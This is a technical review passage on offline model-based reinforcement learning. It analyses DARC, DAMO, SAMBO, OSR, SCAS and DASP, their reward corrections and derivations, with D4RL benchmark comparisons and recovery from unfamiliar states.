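A single classifier on whole transitions does not give Δ*r*, since a transition can be rare in the target data simply because the agent seldom takes *a* in *s*. Suppose the state and action occur ten times as often in the source data, and *s'* follows 90% of the time in the source and 10% of the time in the target. The whole transition is then 90 times as common in the source, so the target-to-source log ratio is −4.50. Eysenbach and colleagues train a second classifier on the state and action alone. Its log ratio is −2.30, and subtracting it leaves −2.20, which is log(0.1/0.9).

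Eysenbach and colleagues prove that DARC's policy is close to the best one for the target if two conditions hold. Every transition that is possible in the target must also be possible in the source, and the target's best policy must earn a similar reward in both environments. If those rewards differ by at most 2*R*√(ε/2), where *R* is the highest return any trajectory can have and ε is a tolerance, then DARC's policy falls short of the best by at most 4*R*√(ε/2), counting the randomness bonus. The source's best policy may do badly in the target. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried weighting the source data by the ratio itself instead of adding its logarithm to the reward, but this performed poorly.

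DARC is not an offline method, since it regularly runs the current policy in the target and adds the new transitions to the classifiers' training data. When the policy starts taking a new action, the target data soon include that action and its true outcome, which cannot happen with a fixed dataset. For an unrecorded *a* in *s*, both classifiers would train only on imagined examples and would give a probability near 1 that the example is imagined. The correction is then the difference between two large extrapolated numbers, and it carries no information about whether *s*₁ or *s*₂ follows.

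### Fixed data and two sources of difference

Offline methods have simplified the correction in ways that change what it measures. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Regularizing a Model-based Policy Stationary Distribution to Stabilize Offline Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the state-action pairs that a policy visits in the real environment to resemble those in the dataset. Since the real visits are unknown offline, they used the triangle inequality to put the model in between:

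$$D(\text{data},\text{real})\;\le\;D(\text{data},\text{model})+D(\text{model},\text{real})$$

Here "real" and "model" stand for the policy's long-run visits in each environment, and *D* is a statistical distance. The distance from the data to the model's visits can be estimated from samples, and the proof shows that this takes only one imagined step from each recorded pair, not long simulated trajectories. Yang and colleagues prove a two-part bound on the distance between the model's visits and the real ones. The first part is the model's average error on recorded pairs, which can be ignored when training the policy because it does not depend on the policy. The second compares the policy's actions with the recorded actions in recorded states.

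The requirement that the policy behave the same in the model and in reality thus becomes a requirement that it act much as the behaviour policy did. SDM-GAN trains a classifier to tell recorded state-action pairs from the policy's, trains the actor to fool it, and leaves the reward unchanged. On the original release of nine locomotion datasets it averages 61.8, against 56.8 for COMBO, 42.0 for MOPO and 68.4 for the model-free TD3+BC. It did much better on mazes and robot hands, where it had the highest score on five of seven datasets. It also had to learn the rule that ends an episode, which the other model-based methods in the comparison took from the environment. Imagined data helped, since a half-and-half mixture of real and imagined transitions beat one with 80% real transitions on 11 of 16 datasets, but training mostly or only on imagined data generally gave lower and less stable scores.

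Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SAMBO-RL*, went back to correcting the reward. They write the ratio between the trajectories in the training data and those that the policy would really produce as a product of two factors. "Model bias" is the ratio of the model's transition probabilities to the real ones, and "policy shift" is the ratio of the data-collecting policy's action probabilities to those of the policy in training. Their corrected reward is

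$$\tilde r=\log r+\alpha\log\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{q(s'\mid s,a)}+\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_c(a\mid s)}$$

where *p* is the real dynamics, *q* the dynamics that produced the training data and π<sub>*c*</sub> the policy that produced it. On imagined transitions the α term works as a penalty. On recorded transitions the β term pays the policy for departing from the behaviour policy, on the argument that recorded data otherwise pull it back. The bonus was harmful alone. On halfcheetah random and one NeoRL walker2d dataset, SAMBO without the α term did worse than with neither term, and it did best with both.

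This formula departs from its theory in two ways. First, it estimates the α term with a single classifier on whole transitions, leaving out the second classifier that DARC uses to correct for how often each state and action occurs. A perfectly predicted transition therefore still loses reward if the policy takes *a* more often than the behaviour policy did. Second, the theory gives this term a weight of 1/((1 − γ)γ<sup>*t*</sup>) at step *t*, which makes the corrected objective a lower bound on (the logarithm of) the real return. At γ = 0.99 that weight is at least 100, but Luo and colleagues tested α between 0 and 0.05 on halfcheetah and found that the highest values made the policy too cautious. The bound no longer holds at weights this small.

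### DAMO's split of the divergence

Zhou and colleagues start from a single requirement. Let *d*<sub>data</sub> be the distribution of transitions in the dataset, *d*<sub>model</sub> the policy's visitation distribution in the learned model and *d*<sub>real</sub> its visitation distribution in the real environment. The policy should earn a high reward while its real transitions stay close to the recorded ones:

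$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{real}}}[r]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(d_{\text{real}}\,\|\,d_{\text{data}})$$

Multiplying and dividing by *d*<sub>model</sub> inside the logarithm splits the divergence exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(d_{\text{real}}\|d_{\text{data}})=\mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{real}}}\left[\log\frac{d_{\text{model}}}{d_{\text{data}}}\right]+\mathrm{KL}(d_{\text{real}}\|d_{\text{model}})$$

The first part, the data term, compares imagined transitions with recorded ones, and a classifier can estimate its log ratio. The second part, the behaviour term, compares the policy's real transitions with its imagined ones. If a transition makes up 2% of the data, 8% of the policy's imagined transitions and 4% of its real ones, the full log ratio is log(4/2) = 0.69. The data term contributes log(8/2) = 1.39 and the behaviour term log(4/8) = −0.69.

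The model cancels out of this sum, so the starting objective depends only on the policy's real transitions and the recorded ones. A policy therefore gains nothing by behaving the same way in the model and in reality unless its real behaviour also stays near the data. Consistency becomes a separate goal only when Zhou and colleagues replace the second KL divergence with a larger divergence, *D*<sub>f</sub>, which is the average of a convex function *f* of the ratio *d*<sub>real</sub>/*d*<sub>model</sub> over the model's transitions. As long as *D*<sub>f</sub> is at least as large as the KL divergence, and rewards are positive, the new objective is a lower bound on the policy's real return.

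### The maximin form

The objective still contains averages over *d*<sub>real</sub>, which nobody can sample offline. DAMO removes them with a standard duality result:

$$D_f(d_{\text{real}}\|d_{\text{model}})=\max_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{real}}}[y(s,a,s')]-\mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{model}}}[f_\star(y(s,a,s'))]$$

Here *y* can be any function that assigns a number to each transition, and *f*<sub>⋆</sub> is a function derived from *f*, called its conjugate. Because the divergence enters the objective with a minus sign, the maximum over *y* becomes a minimum. Zhou and colleagues then replace α*y* with an expression that contains the critic:

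$$\Phi=r-\alpha\log\frac{d_{\text{model}}}{d_{\text{data}}}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]-Q(s,a)$$

This is the difference between an ordinary Bellman target, with the data term subtracted from the reward, and the critic's current estimate. After the substitution, the only quantity left to average over *d*<sub>real</sub> is *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ*Q*(*s'*, *a'*). Along an episode, the discounted sum of this quantity is *Q*₀ − γ*Q*₁ + γ*Q*₁ − γ²*Q*₂ and so on, where *Q*<sub>*t*</sub> is the critic's value at step *t*. Everything cancels except *Q*₀, the value at the starting state. The result is

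$$\max_\pi\min_Q\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_0,a_0)\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d_{\text{model}}}\left[f_\star\!\left(\Phi/\alpha\right)\right]$$

The algorithm needs only starting states, imagined transitions and a classifier to compute this. Minimising over *Q* lowers the values at the starting states, but lowering the value of any other state and action raises Φ there, which the second term penalises. At the minimum, according to Zhou and colleagues, the critic is the value function for the corrected reward

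$$\tilde r=r-\alpha\log\frac{d_{\text{model}}}{d_{\text{data}}}-\alpha f'\!\left(\frac{d_{\text{real}}}{d_{\text{model}}}\right)$$

This estimate is called dual conservative. The classifier provides the data correction explicitly, while the minimisation is supposed to produce the behaviour correction without an estimate of *d*<sub>real</sub>.

In practice, the model is the same ensemble as in MOPO. Each round of training then does the following:

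1. Generate rollouts of one, three or five steps with the current policy and store them.
2. Update the classifier on equal numbers of recorded and imagined transitions.
3. Compute the log ratio for each transition.
4. Update the critic to minimise the objective above and the actor to maximise it.

In DAMO the actor and critic optimise the same objective, whereas in ordinary actor-critic training the critic minimises its Bellman error and the actor maximises the critic's value. Zhou and colleagues don't keep the objectives identical in their main runs. They always set α to 1 in the actor's update but use values between 0.1 and 3 in the critic's, because large Bellman errors made the actor unstable. A version with the same α in both updates did about as well on halfcheetah medium-expert.

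The formulas DAMO prints for its classifier cannot both be right. The loss lacks its two minus signs, so it has no finite minimum, and minimising it would push *h* towards 0 on recorded transitions. The paper also sets log(*d*<sub>model</sub>/*d*<sub>data</sub>) equal to log(*h*/(1 − *h*)). If *h* is the probability that a transition is real, this ratio is inverted, and the "penalty" would reward the policy for transitions unlike the data. With *h* = 0.2 and α = 2, the reward would rise by 2.77 when it should fall by 2.77. The SAMBO paper, which shares most of its authors with DAMO, prints the loss with the correct signs and correctly uses the same expression for the opposite ratio, real to imagined. The error is probably only in the text, because the data term lowers value estimates in DAMO's experiments, as a correct penalty should.

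### Does the derivation reach the real environment?

The exact duality result requires *y* to be free to take any value for each transition (*s*, *a*, *s'*). DAMO allows only functions of the form Φ/α, so a single number *Q*(*s*, *a*) must produce the values for every possible next state. Zhou and colleagues make this substitution without showing that the result stays exact. A minimum over a smaller set of functions can't be lower than the minimum over all of them, so DAMO's inner problem gives a value at or above the stated objective. The stated objective was useful because it was a lower bound on the real return, but DAMO's value may exceed that return.

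Applying the same duality in reverse shows how large this loss can be. For a convex *f*, the inner minimum equals the policy's best score over all possible dynamics, with each score reduced by a penalty for differing from the model. The real environment is only one of these candidates. DAMO therefore evaluates a policy under a favourable variant of the model, whereas RAMBO evaluates it under an unfavourable one. If the model gave *s*₁ and *s*₂ equal chances after *a*, and the data term treated them alike, DAMO's value would give more weight to *s*₁, the better state.

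The dataset also does not show whether an unrecorded *a* leads to *s*₁ or *s*₂, so DAMO would train the same policy in either case, even though its behaviour term should be large in only one of them. Every offline method has this limit, but it contradicts the claim that minimising over *Q* corrects for the difference between the model and reality.

Since *f'* is increasing, the behaviour correction in the reward most heavily penalises transitions that are more common in reality than in the model. The move from *s* to *s*₂ is the extreme case, but it never appears in a rollout, so the critic has no sample on which to apply the penalty. The move to *s*₁ does appear in rollouts, but it gets the smallest possible penalty because it never happens in reality.

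A smaller problem is the choice of *f*. The lower bound requires *D*<sub>f</sub> to be at least as large as the KL divergence, but the paper uses *f*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)³/3, which is not convex below *x* = 1. If the model gives two transitions probabilities of 40% and 60% and the real probabilities are 10% and 90%, the KL divergence is 0.23 but *D*<sub>f</sub> is −0.03, which slightly rewards the mismatch. The conjugate given in the paper belongs to a different function, *x* + *x*³/3, which is convex but can also give too small a divergence. For model probabilities of 10% and 90% and real probabilities of 0% and 100%, its divergence is 0.078 (after subtracting a constant so that identical distributions score zero), while the KL divergence is 0.105.

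On the D4RL robots, the exact behaviour term, which is the KL divergence from the policy's real transitions to its imagined ones, is infinite for every policy because a Gaussian model gives the simulator's exact next state a probability of zero. The classifier's outputs stay finite because a network trained on limited data learns a smooth boundary, so the size of the penalty depends partly on how the classifier was trained.

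DAMO's code also uses different distributions from its theory. In the theory, the model's visitation distribution comes from rollouts that begin where episodes begin and have an effective horizon of 100 steps. In the code, rollouts begin at random recorded states and last at most five steps. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch in starting states, which arises because the dataset doesn't label which states are initial. The code's rollouts stay close to the data, so the two sets that the classifier compares were likely to overlap anyway.

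Only the data term remains. It lowers the reward of *a* if the behaviour policy seldom took it, and also if *a* leads to *s*₂ in the data but to *s*₁ in the model. The second effect checks the model against the data, and it could work even when all networks in an ensemble agree on the wrong state. But it requires recorded examples of *a* near *s*. Without them, the classifier penalises *s*₁ for being new, whether or not the prediction is correct, much as COMBO's penalty does.

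### What the ablations show

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on hopper medium-expert with each term removed in turn. Without the data term, imagined transitions drifted away from the dataset, value estimates grew too high and the policy scored poorly. Without the behaviour term, imagined transitions matched the data, but the finished policy reached some states in the real environment that its rollouts had not, and its score declined late in training. The full method showed neither problem in the plots.

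The first result is convincing, because a sensible penalty on unfamiliar transitions ought to have this effect and the learning curves agree with the plots. The second is weaker. DAMO never computes the behaviour term separately, so removing it means training the critic or the actor differently, and the difference in results may come from that change. The evidence that the policy behaves alike in the model and in reality consists of plots from one dataset, Hopper medium-expert, with no measurement of how far apart the distributions are. That dataset contains a million expert transitions, and a policy that copies the expert closely would look aligned there under almost any method.

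Another experiment kept DAMO's corrections but replaced the shared objective with standard off-policy training. The table compares the critic's average value for OOD state-action pairs with the real value on the medium-expert datasets.

| | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared objective (DAMO) | 95.2 | 213.0 | 231.7 |
| Standard off-policy training | 101.4 | 219.4 | Diverged |
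| Real value | 819.6 | 269.6 | 299.7 |

The shared objective evidently prevented a collapse on walker2d, but it made little difference on the other two robots, and both versions undervalued the halfcheetah pairs by a factor of about eight. These results are useful evidence about stability, but they don't show that the critic learned which next states are wrong, since its estimates can stay low without that. The explosion on walker2d also resembles the edge-of-reach failures that occur even with perfect dynamics.

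### How DAMO's scores compare

On the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, Zhou and colleagues report average scores of 74.4 for DAMO and 72.2 for MOBILE, which they retrained. The scores for individual datasets in their table average 74.1 and 73.2, so DAMO's lead is about one point. Each method scores higher on six datasets. DAMO's figures come from four runs, with the rollout length, the actor's learning rate and α chosen for each dataset.

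MOBILE's published scores, which Sims and colleagues also tabulate, average 80.0. The table below groups all of these scores by dataset type and adds SAMBO, which the DAMO paper discusses but leaves out of its comparison.

| Datasets | DAMO | SAMBO | MOBILE, retrained by Zhou and colleagues | MOBILE, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.8 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 29.7 |
| Medium | 82.7 | 83.5 | 86.9 | 89.6 |
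| Medium-replay | 83.6 | 88.1 | 69.9 | 88.5 |
| Medium-expert | 108.3 | 105.0 | 107.4 | 112.0 |
| All twelve | 74.1 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 80.0 |

DAMO's lead in average score depends on one result. On hopper medium-replay, the retrained MOBILE scored 57.7, but its published score is 103.9. Using the published score for that task alone would raise the retrained MOBILE's average to 77.0, above DAMO's. Even if the low score was just a weak run, it shouldn't decide which method has the best average.

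DAMO scored 0.0 on walker2d random, where the retrained MOBILE scored 21.6. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the maximin problem may have many saddle points where training gets stuck, and say that this needs further study. An objective that keeps a policy close to its data also helps little when a random policy produced the data. DAMO did best on the medium-expert datasets, where copying the data is a good strategy.

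The evidence for SAMBO is somewhat better on NeoRL, where it averages 60.4 across nine datasets. MOBILE's published average is 60.7, but Luo and colleagues got 51.7 when they ran its official code. More than half of that gap comes from one hopper dataset, where the published score was 87.8 and the re-run gave 42.3.

### When the classifier has few real examples

The DAMO and SAMBO papers both list the classifier's accuracy as a main limitation, since a poor classifier gives the wrong reward and destabilises training. Evidence on how well such classifiers work with fixed data comes from a related problem, in which an algorithm has a large dataset from a source robot and a small one from a target robot with different dynamics. The source robot's transitions correspond to a faulty model's predictions.

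*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 24 tasks where the target robot had different gravity or limb sizes, with only 5,000 target transitions. IQL, trained on the mixed data without correction, averaged 28.2. DARA, which applies a DARC-like classifier penalty to the source rewards, averaged 28.0, so the penalty had no overall benefit.

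Yan and colleagues suspect that 5,000 transitions are too few to train a reliable classifier, but their own tests with more data cast some doubt on this. On four tasks with 100,000 target transitions, DARA averaged 36.4 and uncorrected IQL averaged 37.0. Four tasks are not many, but if scarcity were the whole explanation, twenty times as much real data should have given DARA some advantage.

Their alternative, selective transition correction (STC), changes the action recorded in each source transition. An inverse model, trained on the target data, predicts the action that leads from one state to the next. STC keeps *s* and *s'* and replaces the recorded action with the predicted one. If a push of 5 moves the source robot from *s* to *s'* and the heavier target robot needs a push of 7, the corrected transition records a push of 7. STC then adjusts the reward for the change in action, using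 the slope of a learned reward model.

The inverse model can be wrong too, so STC checks each correction with a forward model, also trained on the target data. The forward model predicts the next state from the original action and from the corrected one, and STC accepts the corrected action if its prediction error is less than λ times the original's. Yan and colleagues set λ to 1 or 5, depending on the task. At 5, STC can accept a correction with nearly five times the error of the original transition, which is odd because the filter is meant to be conservative.

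STC averaged 43.6 on the 24 tasks and scored highest on 18. The best competitor, which discards source transitions that look unlike the target's, averaged 34.1. The theory does not explain this gain, because it assumes that the two robots' dynamics differ by at most ε and bounds the difference after correction by ε plus the inverse model's error, which is no tighter. The experiments support STC more strongly than the theory does, though its score of 53 on hopper with changed limbs and expert target data had a standard deviation of 50.

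STC works because the source data contain real movements of a similar robot, which provide information that the target data lack. A learned model's rollouts contain no such information. If action *a* is unrecorded in state *s* and the model wrongly predicts that it leads to *s*₁, an inverse model trained on the same dataset is likely to output *a* for the transition from *s* to *s*₁, and a forward model trained on it is likely to predict *s*₁ as well.

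## Can a policy be taught to return from unfamiliar states?

A policy that reaches *s*₂ despite these precautions still has to choose an action there. This can't always be avoided, because an unseen starting state or a chance event can take a policy out of the data as easily as a wrong prediction can. *Back to the Manifold* (2022), a robotics paper, points out that offline reinforcement learning has no mechanism for recovering afterwards. For policies that imitate demonstrations, the paper proposes a second policy that moves the robot in the direction where the recorded states become denser. This is simple if each action moves a robot's hand a short way in a chosen direction. A running robot has no single action that takes it back towards the data, so an algorithm has to work out where each action leads.

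Four methods train a policy to come back using only recorded data. Each takes a recorded state *s* and adds a little random noise to every coordinate:

$$\tilde s = s+\beta\,\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The noisy state *s̃* represents one the policy might drift into, and an extra term in the training loss favours actions that lead from *s̃* back to the data. In most versions the critic still trains only on recorded states, so its estimates at *s̃* are guesses, and the actor learns what to do there from the extra term instead.

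For example, suppose the state is a position on a line and each action is added to it. One recorded transition goes from 0 to 1 with an action of 1. If noise shifts the start to 0.1, an action of 0.9 brings the agent back to the recorded path at 1, but repeating the recorded action overshoots to 1.1.

### SDC: aim for the next state the data would have reached

Zhang, Shao and colleagues introduced SDC in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They note that a million recorded halfcheetah transitions contain only about 1,000 starting states. Each of a starting state's 17 coordinates varies at random between −0.1 and 0.1, so a test episode will nearly always begin in a state that is not in the data.

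SDC trains two networks besides the actor and critic. *M* is an ordinary learned model, built as an ensemble. *U* takes only a state and generates a next state that the behaviour policy would probably have reached from it. The policy then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,\pi(s))\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_s\left[\mathrm{MMD}\big(M(\tilde s,\pi(\tilde s)),\,U(s)\big)\right]\le\eta$$

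Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of samples are. SDC draws four samples from each network and sets η to 0.05. In the example, *M* predicts that taking action 1 from state 0.1 leads to state 1.1, while *U* generates state 1, so the constraint pushes the action towards 0.9.

The clearest test is a small navigation task on a map that runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, with an obstacle between the start and the goal. All the recorded paths began at heights of 0.8 or below, and the test episodes began between 0.8 and 0.9. SDC did far better than CQL and BEAR, another method that keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy. CQL and BEAR followed the recorded behaviour from the wrong height and failed. SDC also failed when the noise was too small, because the policy never trained on unfamiliar states, and when it was too large, because the target was too far from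 any state the agent could reach.

### OSR: ask which action leads back

In 2023, Jiang, Yao and Tan, in *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, objected that an accurate forward model is not always practical for complicated environments. Their method, OSR, uses an inverse model *I*, of the kind that STC trains. The policy learns to copy the action that *I* predicts for the move from *s̃* to *s'*:

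$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(I(a\mid\tilde s,s')\,\|\,\pi(a\mid\tilde s)\big)\right]$$

Here *s'* is the recorded next state, without noise. The term is added to CQL's usual training. A variant, OSR-v, raises the critic's value for the inverse model's action at the noisy state and lowers it for the policy's own action.

### SCAS: prefer the better recorded states

Mao and colleagues argued in 2024 that returning to just any recorded state is a poor aim when much of the data comes from bad behaviour. Their method, SCAS, starts from the distribution *N*(*s'*|*s*) of next states that the behaviour policy reaches from *s*, and tilts it towards valuable ones:

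$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(N^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid\tilde s,\pi(\tilde s))\big)\right],\qquad N^*(s'\mid s)\propto e^{\alpha V(s')}N(s'\mid s)$$

If two next states follow *s* equally often in the data and have estimated values of 6 and 4, and α is 1, the target gives them weights of 88% and 12%. A state that never follows *s* in the data has a weight of zero, however high its estimated value.

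This also suppresses unfamiliar actions, so SCAS needs no separate term for them. In the running example, suppose the data contain *b* at *s* but not *a*. The model predicts that *a* leads to *s*₁, which is not among the recorded successors of *s*, so the term pulls the policy towards *b* even though *a* has the higher critic value. As with MAC's imitated chunks, the policy would choose *b* even if the model's prediction for *a* were correct.

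### DASP: any well-covered state will do

The most recent method, DASP, drops the requirement of returning to particular states. Jiang, Jiang and Tan, in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, reward the policy for reaching any next state that is common in the data:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,\pi(s))\right]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde s}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid\tilde s,\pi(\tilde s))}\left[\log d(\hat s')\right]$$

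One set of networks supplies both *P̂*, the learned prediction of the next state, and *d*, the density of recorded states. An encoder compresses a state and action into a short random code, a second encoder compresses the next state into another code, and a decoder turns a code back into a next state. The training loss is the sum of the decoder's error, the distance of the first code from a standard normal distribution, and the distance between the two codes. The first encoder and the decoder together predict the next state. The same loss, evaluated on that prediction, serves as the density score, capped so that the policy gains nothing by moving to ever denser regions.

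The printed formula has the wrong sign, so it makes the policy maximise the loss, which is large for unfamiliar outcomes. The paper reports exponentials of the score between 0.19 and 0.64, which require a negative score. The loss can't be negative, so the code presumably reverses the sign.

The score has another weakness during policy training, when the "next state" is the decoder's own output. The decoder's error is then small whether or not the prediction is right, so the score must depend mostly on the two code distances, which measure how well the networks agree with one another.

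### What the extra term adds on D4RL

The OSR and DASP papers report scores for fifteen locomotion datasets. The averages below exclude the three expert datasets so that they cover the same twelve as the averages in earlier sections.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| CQL | 52.4 |
| SDC | 60.5 |
| SCAS | 67.5 |
| OSR | 69.2 |
| EDAC (many critics, no recovery term) | 76.0 |
| RORL (many critics, smoothed against small changes of state) | 79.3 |
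| OSR-10 (OSR with ten critics) | 79.9 |
| DASP | 83.2 |

SDC and OSR add their terms to CQL, so CQL is the natural comparison, but the CQL scores here look low. Qiao and colleagues got an average of 59.1 when they ran it. Against that score, SDC would lead by about one point and OSR by ten. The extra critics matter as much as the recovery term. Going from two critics to ten raised OSR's score by almost 11 points, and OSR-10 is only 4 points above EDAC.

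SDC's advantage was clearer when good data were scarce. Zhang and colleagues mixed expert and random data for each robot in five proportions, with the random share rising from 50% to 90%. On halfcheetah, SDC averaged 84.6 across the five mixtures and CQL averaged 47.3. SDC led by 6 points on walker2d, where CQL won two of the five comparisons, and by 2 points on hopper.

The source of DASP's lead is less clear. The printed algorithm trains two critics with the plain Bellman update and no pessimism, yet it scored 104.8 on hopper medium with the recovery term's weight, α, at only 0.01. Plain SAC, trained offline with much the same update, fails on that dataset. Either a very small recovery weight is enough to prevent this failure, or the code contains a safeguard missing from the printed algorithm. Jiang, Jiang and Tan also chose α for each robot by its score on the medium datasets. On the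 six ant mazes, DASP and SCAS scored almost the same, at 68.6 and 68.5.

### Knocking the robots off course

Ordinary D4RL episodes contain no disturbances, so they hardly test recovery. Jiang, Yao and Tan built a harder test. They trained policies on the medium-expert datasets, then simulated an outside force by making each robot take random actions for 5, 10 or 20 steps. They describe these actions as Gaussian noise with a magnitude of 0.001. Adding noise that small to the policy's own actions would change almost nothing, so the noise presumably replaced them, leaving the robot nearly limp. Twenty steps last a second on halfcheetah but only 0.16 seconds on hopper and walker2d.

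The table averages the scores over the three robots.

| Random steps | CQL | SDC | OSR | OSR-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 106.5 | 107.4 | 108.4 |
| 5 | 82.6 | 105.2 | 106.3 | 107.1 |
| 10 | 75.9 | 104.3 | 105.0 | 107.2 |
| 20 | 49.5 | 89.4 | 102.6 | 97.4 |

This is the best evidence for recovery training. OSR is CQL with one added term, and its lead over CQL grows from 17 points without a disturbance to 53 after 20 random steps. A term that only improved ordinary running would not be expected to widen the lead this way. The averages come from four runs per robot. SDC, which relies on a forward model, held up almost as well as OSR until the longest disturbance.

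The DASP paper repeated the test with policies trained on the medium datasets, again at three levels of force.

| Disturbance | RORL | SDC | OSR-10 | DASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 73.2 | 91.5 | 95.9 |
| Slight | 82.9 | 67.3 | 84.2 | 84.6 |
| Moderate | 76.2 | 64.1 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| Large | 63.1 | 58.3 | 78.0 | 77.7 |

DASP and OSR-10 score about the same at every disturbed setting. DASP scores higher without disturbance, so it loses more, dropping 19% under the large disturbance against 15% for OSR-10. The DASP paper reports smaller percentage losses than its scores imply. It gives a loss of 14.4% for walker2d under the large force, but a fall from 108.6 to 89.1 is 18%. RORL, which has no recovery term and relies on smoothing, loses 31%. The comparison does not include SCAS.

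Even a slight disturbance lowered OSR-10's score by 7 points on the medium data, whereas it lowered OSR's score by 1 point on the medium-expert data. One likely reason is that the medium data come from a single policy and cover fewer states, so the same push moves the robot further outside that coverage.

These tests move the robot without changing gravity, friction or its body, so they show how a policy handles an unfamiliar state but not how it handles an environment that behaves differently from the recorded one.

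### Recovery relies on the prediction that failed

An algorithm must know where actions lead from an unfamiliar state before it can teach a policy which one leads back. In the running example, one action at *s*₂ is worth 4 and the other is worth nothing. Suppose *s*₂ is close enough to a recorded state for the noise to reach it, and the model wrongly predicts that the worthless action leads back to the data while the good one doesn't. SDC, SCAS and DASP would then all train the policy to take the worthless action, whereas without recovery training it might have chosen the good one by luck.

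SDC partly addresses model error by predicting only one step ahead, where Zhang and colleagues say the model is highly accurate, and by pulling the agent back as soon as it strays, so errors have no time to build up. But accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide to the model's accuracy in SDC, which queries it at noisy states with actions from the new policy. With little noise, the model is probably still accurate, but the policy has little to recover from. More noise makes the training more useful and the predictions less reliable. Though SDC trains an ensemble of networks, its loss does not give less weight to predictions on which they disagree.

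The loss also relies on the model to predict the effects of actions accurately, because the policy learns from how the predicted next state changes with the action. A model with the low sensitivity to actions that Nam and colleagues measured can predict the recorded path well and still teach the policy poor actions for returning to it.

OSR avoids a forward model, but it trains its inverse model on incorrect transitions. It adds noise to *s* but keeps the recorded action and next state, so its training data show the action of 1 leading from 0.1 to 1, when it actually leads to 1.1. The inverse model can learn the correct action, 0.9, only from other recorded transitions that reach 1 from different starting points.

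An inverse model learns to recover mainly where the data already contain recoveries. Suppose the recorded states that lead to the same *s'* are spread around their average with standard deviation τ, and the best possible inverse model is trained on copies of them with added noise of standard deviation β. At a state some distance from the average, the model's action leaves a fraction β²/(τ² + β²) of that distance uncorrected. If the data are ten times as spread out as the noise, about 1% remains, and if the two are equal, half remains. If the data are ten times narrower than the noise, so that the noisy states are unfamiliar, about 99% remains and the policy nearly repeats the recorded action.

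In an ablation on the three medium-expert datasets, CQL alone averaged 90.7 and OSR averaged 107.4. Copying the recorded action at the noisy state, with no inverse model, averaged 104.1, so most of OSR's gain on undisturbed tests doesn't depend on knowing which action leads back to familiar states.

OSR's theory does not remove the difficulty either. Jiang, Yao and Tan prove that copying the inverse model makes the policy's next states from *s̃* match those in the data, but their proof assumes that the behaviour policy would reach nearly the same next states from *s̃* as from *s*. That is close to assuming that no correction is needed.

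### The dispute over random environments

In a 2025 version of the DASP paper, Jiang, Jiang and Tan criticise SCAS for relying on a dynamics model to predict the next state accurately, which they call "particularly disadvantageous in the case of stochastic dynamics". For instance, an action might lead to state −1 or state 1 with equal probability, with both states well covered by the data. A model that predicts only the average would output 0, a state that never occurs, and SCAS would judge the action by that prediction.

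The SCAS paper came out before this criticism. Its objective offers a partial defence because it compares whole distributions, so it can be used with a model that represents both outcomes. The target itself is a more serious difficulty. If chance decides whether the next state is worth 6 or 4, no action can produce the 88–12 split that the SCAS target specifies.

The conference version drops the remark about stochastic dynamics and claims more broadly that OSR and SCAS are highly sensitive to errors in separately trained dynamics models. This is only partly fair to OSR, which has no forward model. DASP also predicts the next state, but it uses the networks that estimate density instead of a separate model. This makes the method more compact but doesn't make the prediction more accurate. DASP can at least represent several possible outcomes, because it samples a random code before decoding.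 The main experiments don't test whether this helps, since the benchmark's robots follow deterministic physics.

To check DASP's predictions, Jiang, Jiang and Tan paired recorded states with two sets of actions, safe ones from a well-trained policy and random ones. They computed the average safety score once with the real next states and once with DASP's predictions.

| Next state from | Actions | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
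|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real dynamics | Safe | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| DASP's prediction | Safe | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Real dynamics | Random | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| DASP's prediction | Random | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The agreement is close, and it extends to random actions that the data may lack. But the starting states came from the dataset, while recovery starts from states outside it. Averages can also agree when individual predictions are wrong.

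### How far from the data does it work?

The noise in training is tiny. OSR's main runs used a β between 0.001 and 0.005, although the starting states of halfcheetah already vary by up to 0.1 per coordinate. Larger noise did not extend the policy's range. With the recovery term's weight held at 0.5, the scores on the medium-expert datasets were:

| Noise β | Halfcheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
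| 0.001 | 94.6 | 112.9 | 114.1 |
| 0.01 | 82.3 | 17.1 | 83.3 |
| 0.1 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 16.8 |

A wrong transition can carry a policy much further than this. In the version of the running example where *s*₁ is at 0 and *s*₂ is at 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 around *s*₁ would never reach *s*₂, which is 200 standard deviations away. Recovery training would therefore never sample *s*₂, and the policy would have to generalise from corrections it learned very close to the data.

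The disturbance tests show that a policy can sometimes be taught to return from unfamiliar states. Twenty random steps probably moved the robots much further than the training noise did, and OSR kept 96% of its score on medium-expert data. But the scores do not show how far from the data the robots ended up, and the random steps made up at most 2% of a full episode. A more direct test would start the simulated robot at increasing distances from the nearest recorded state and plot its total reward against that distance.

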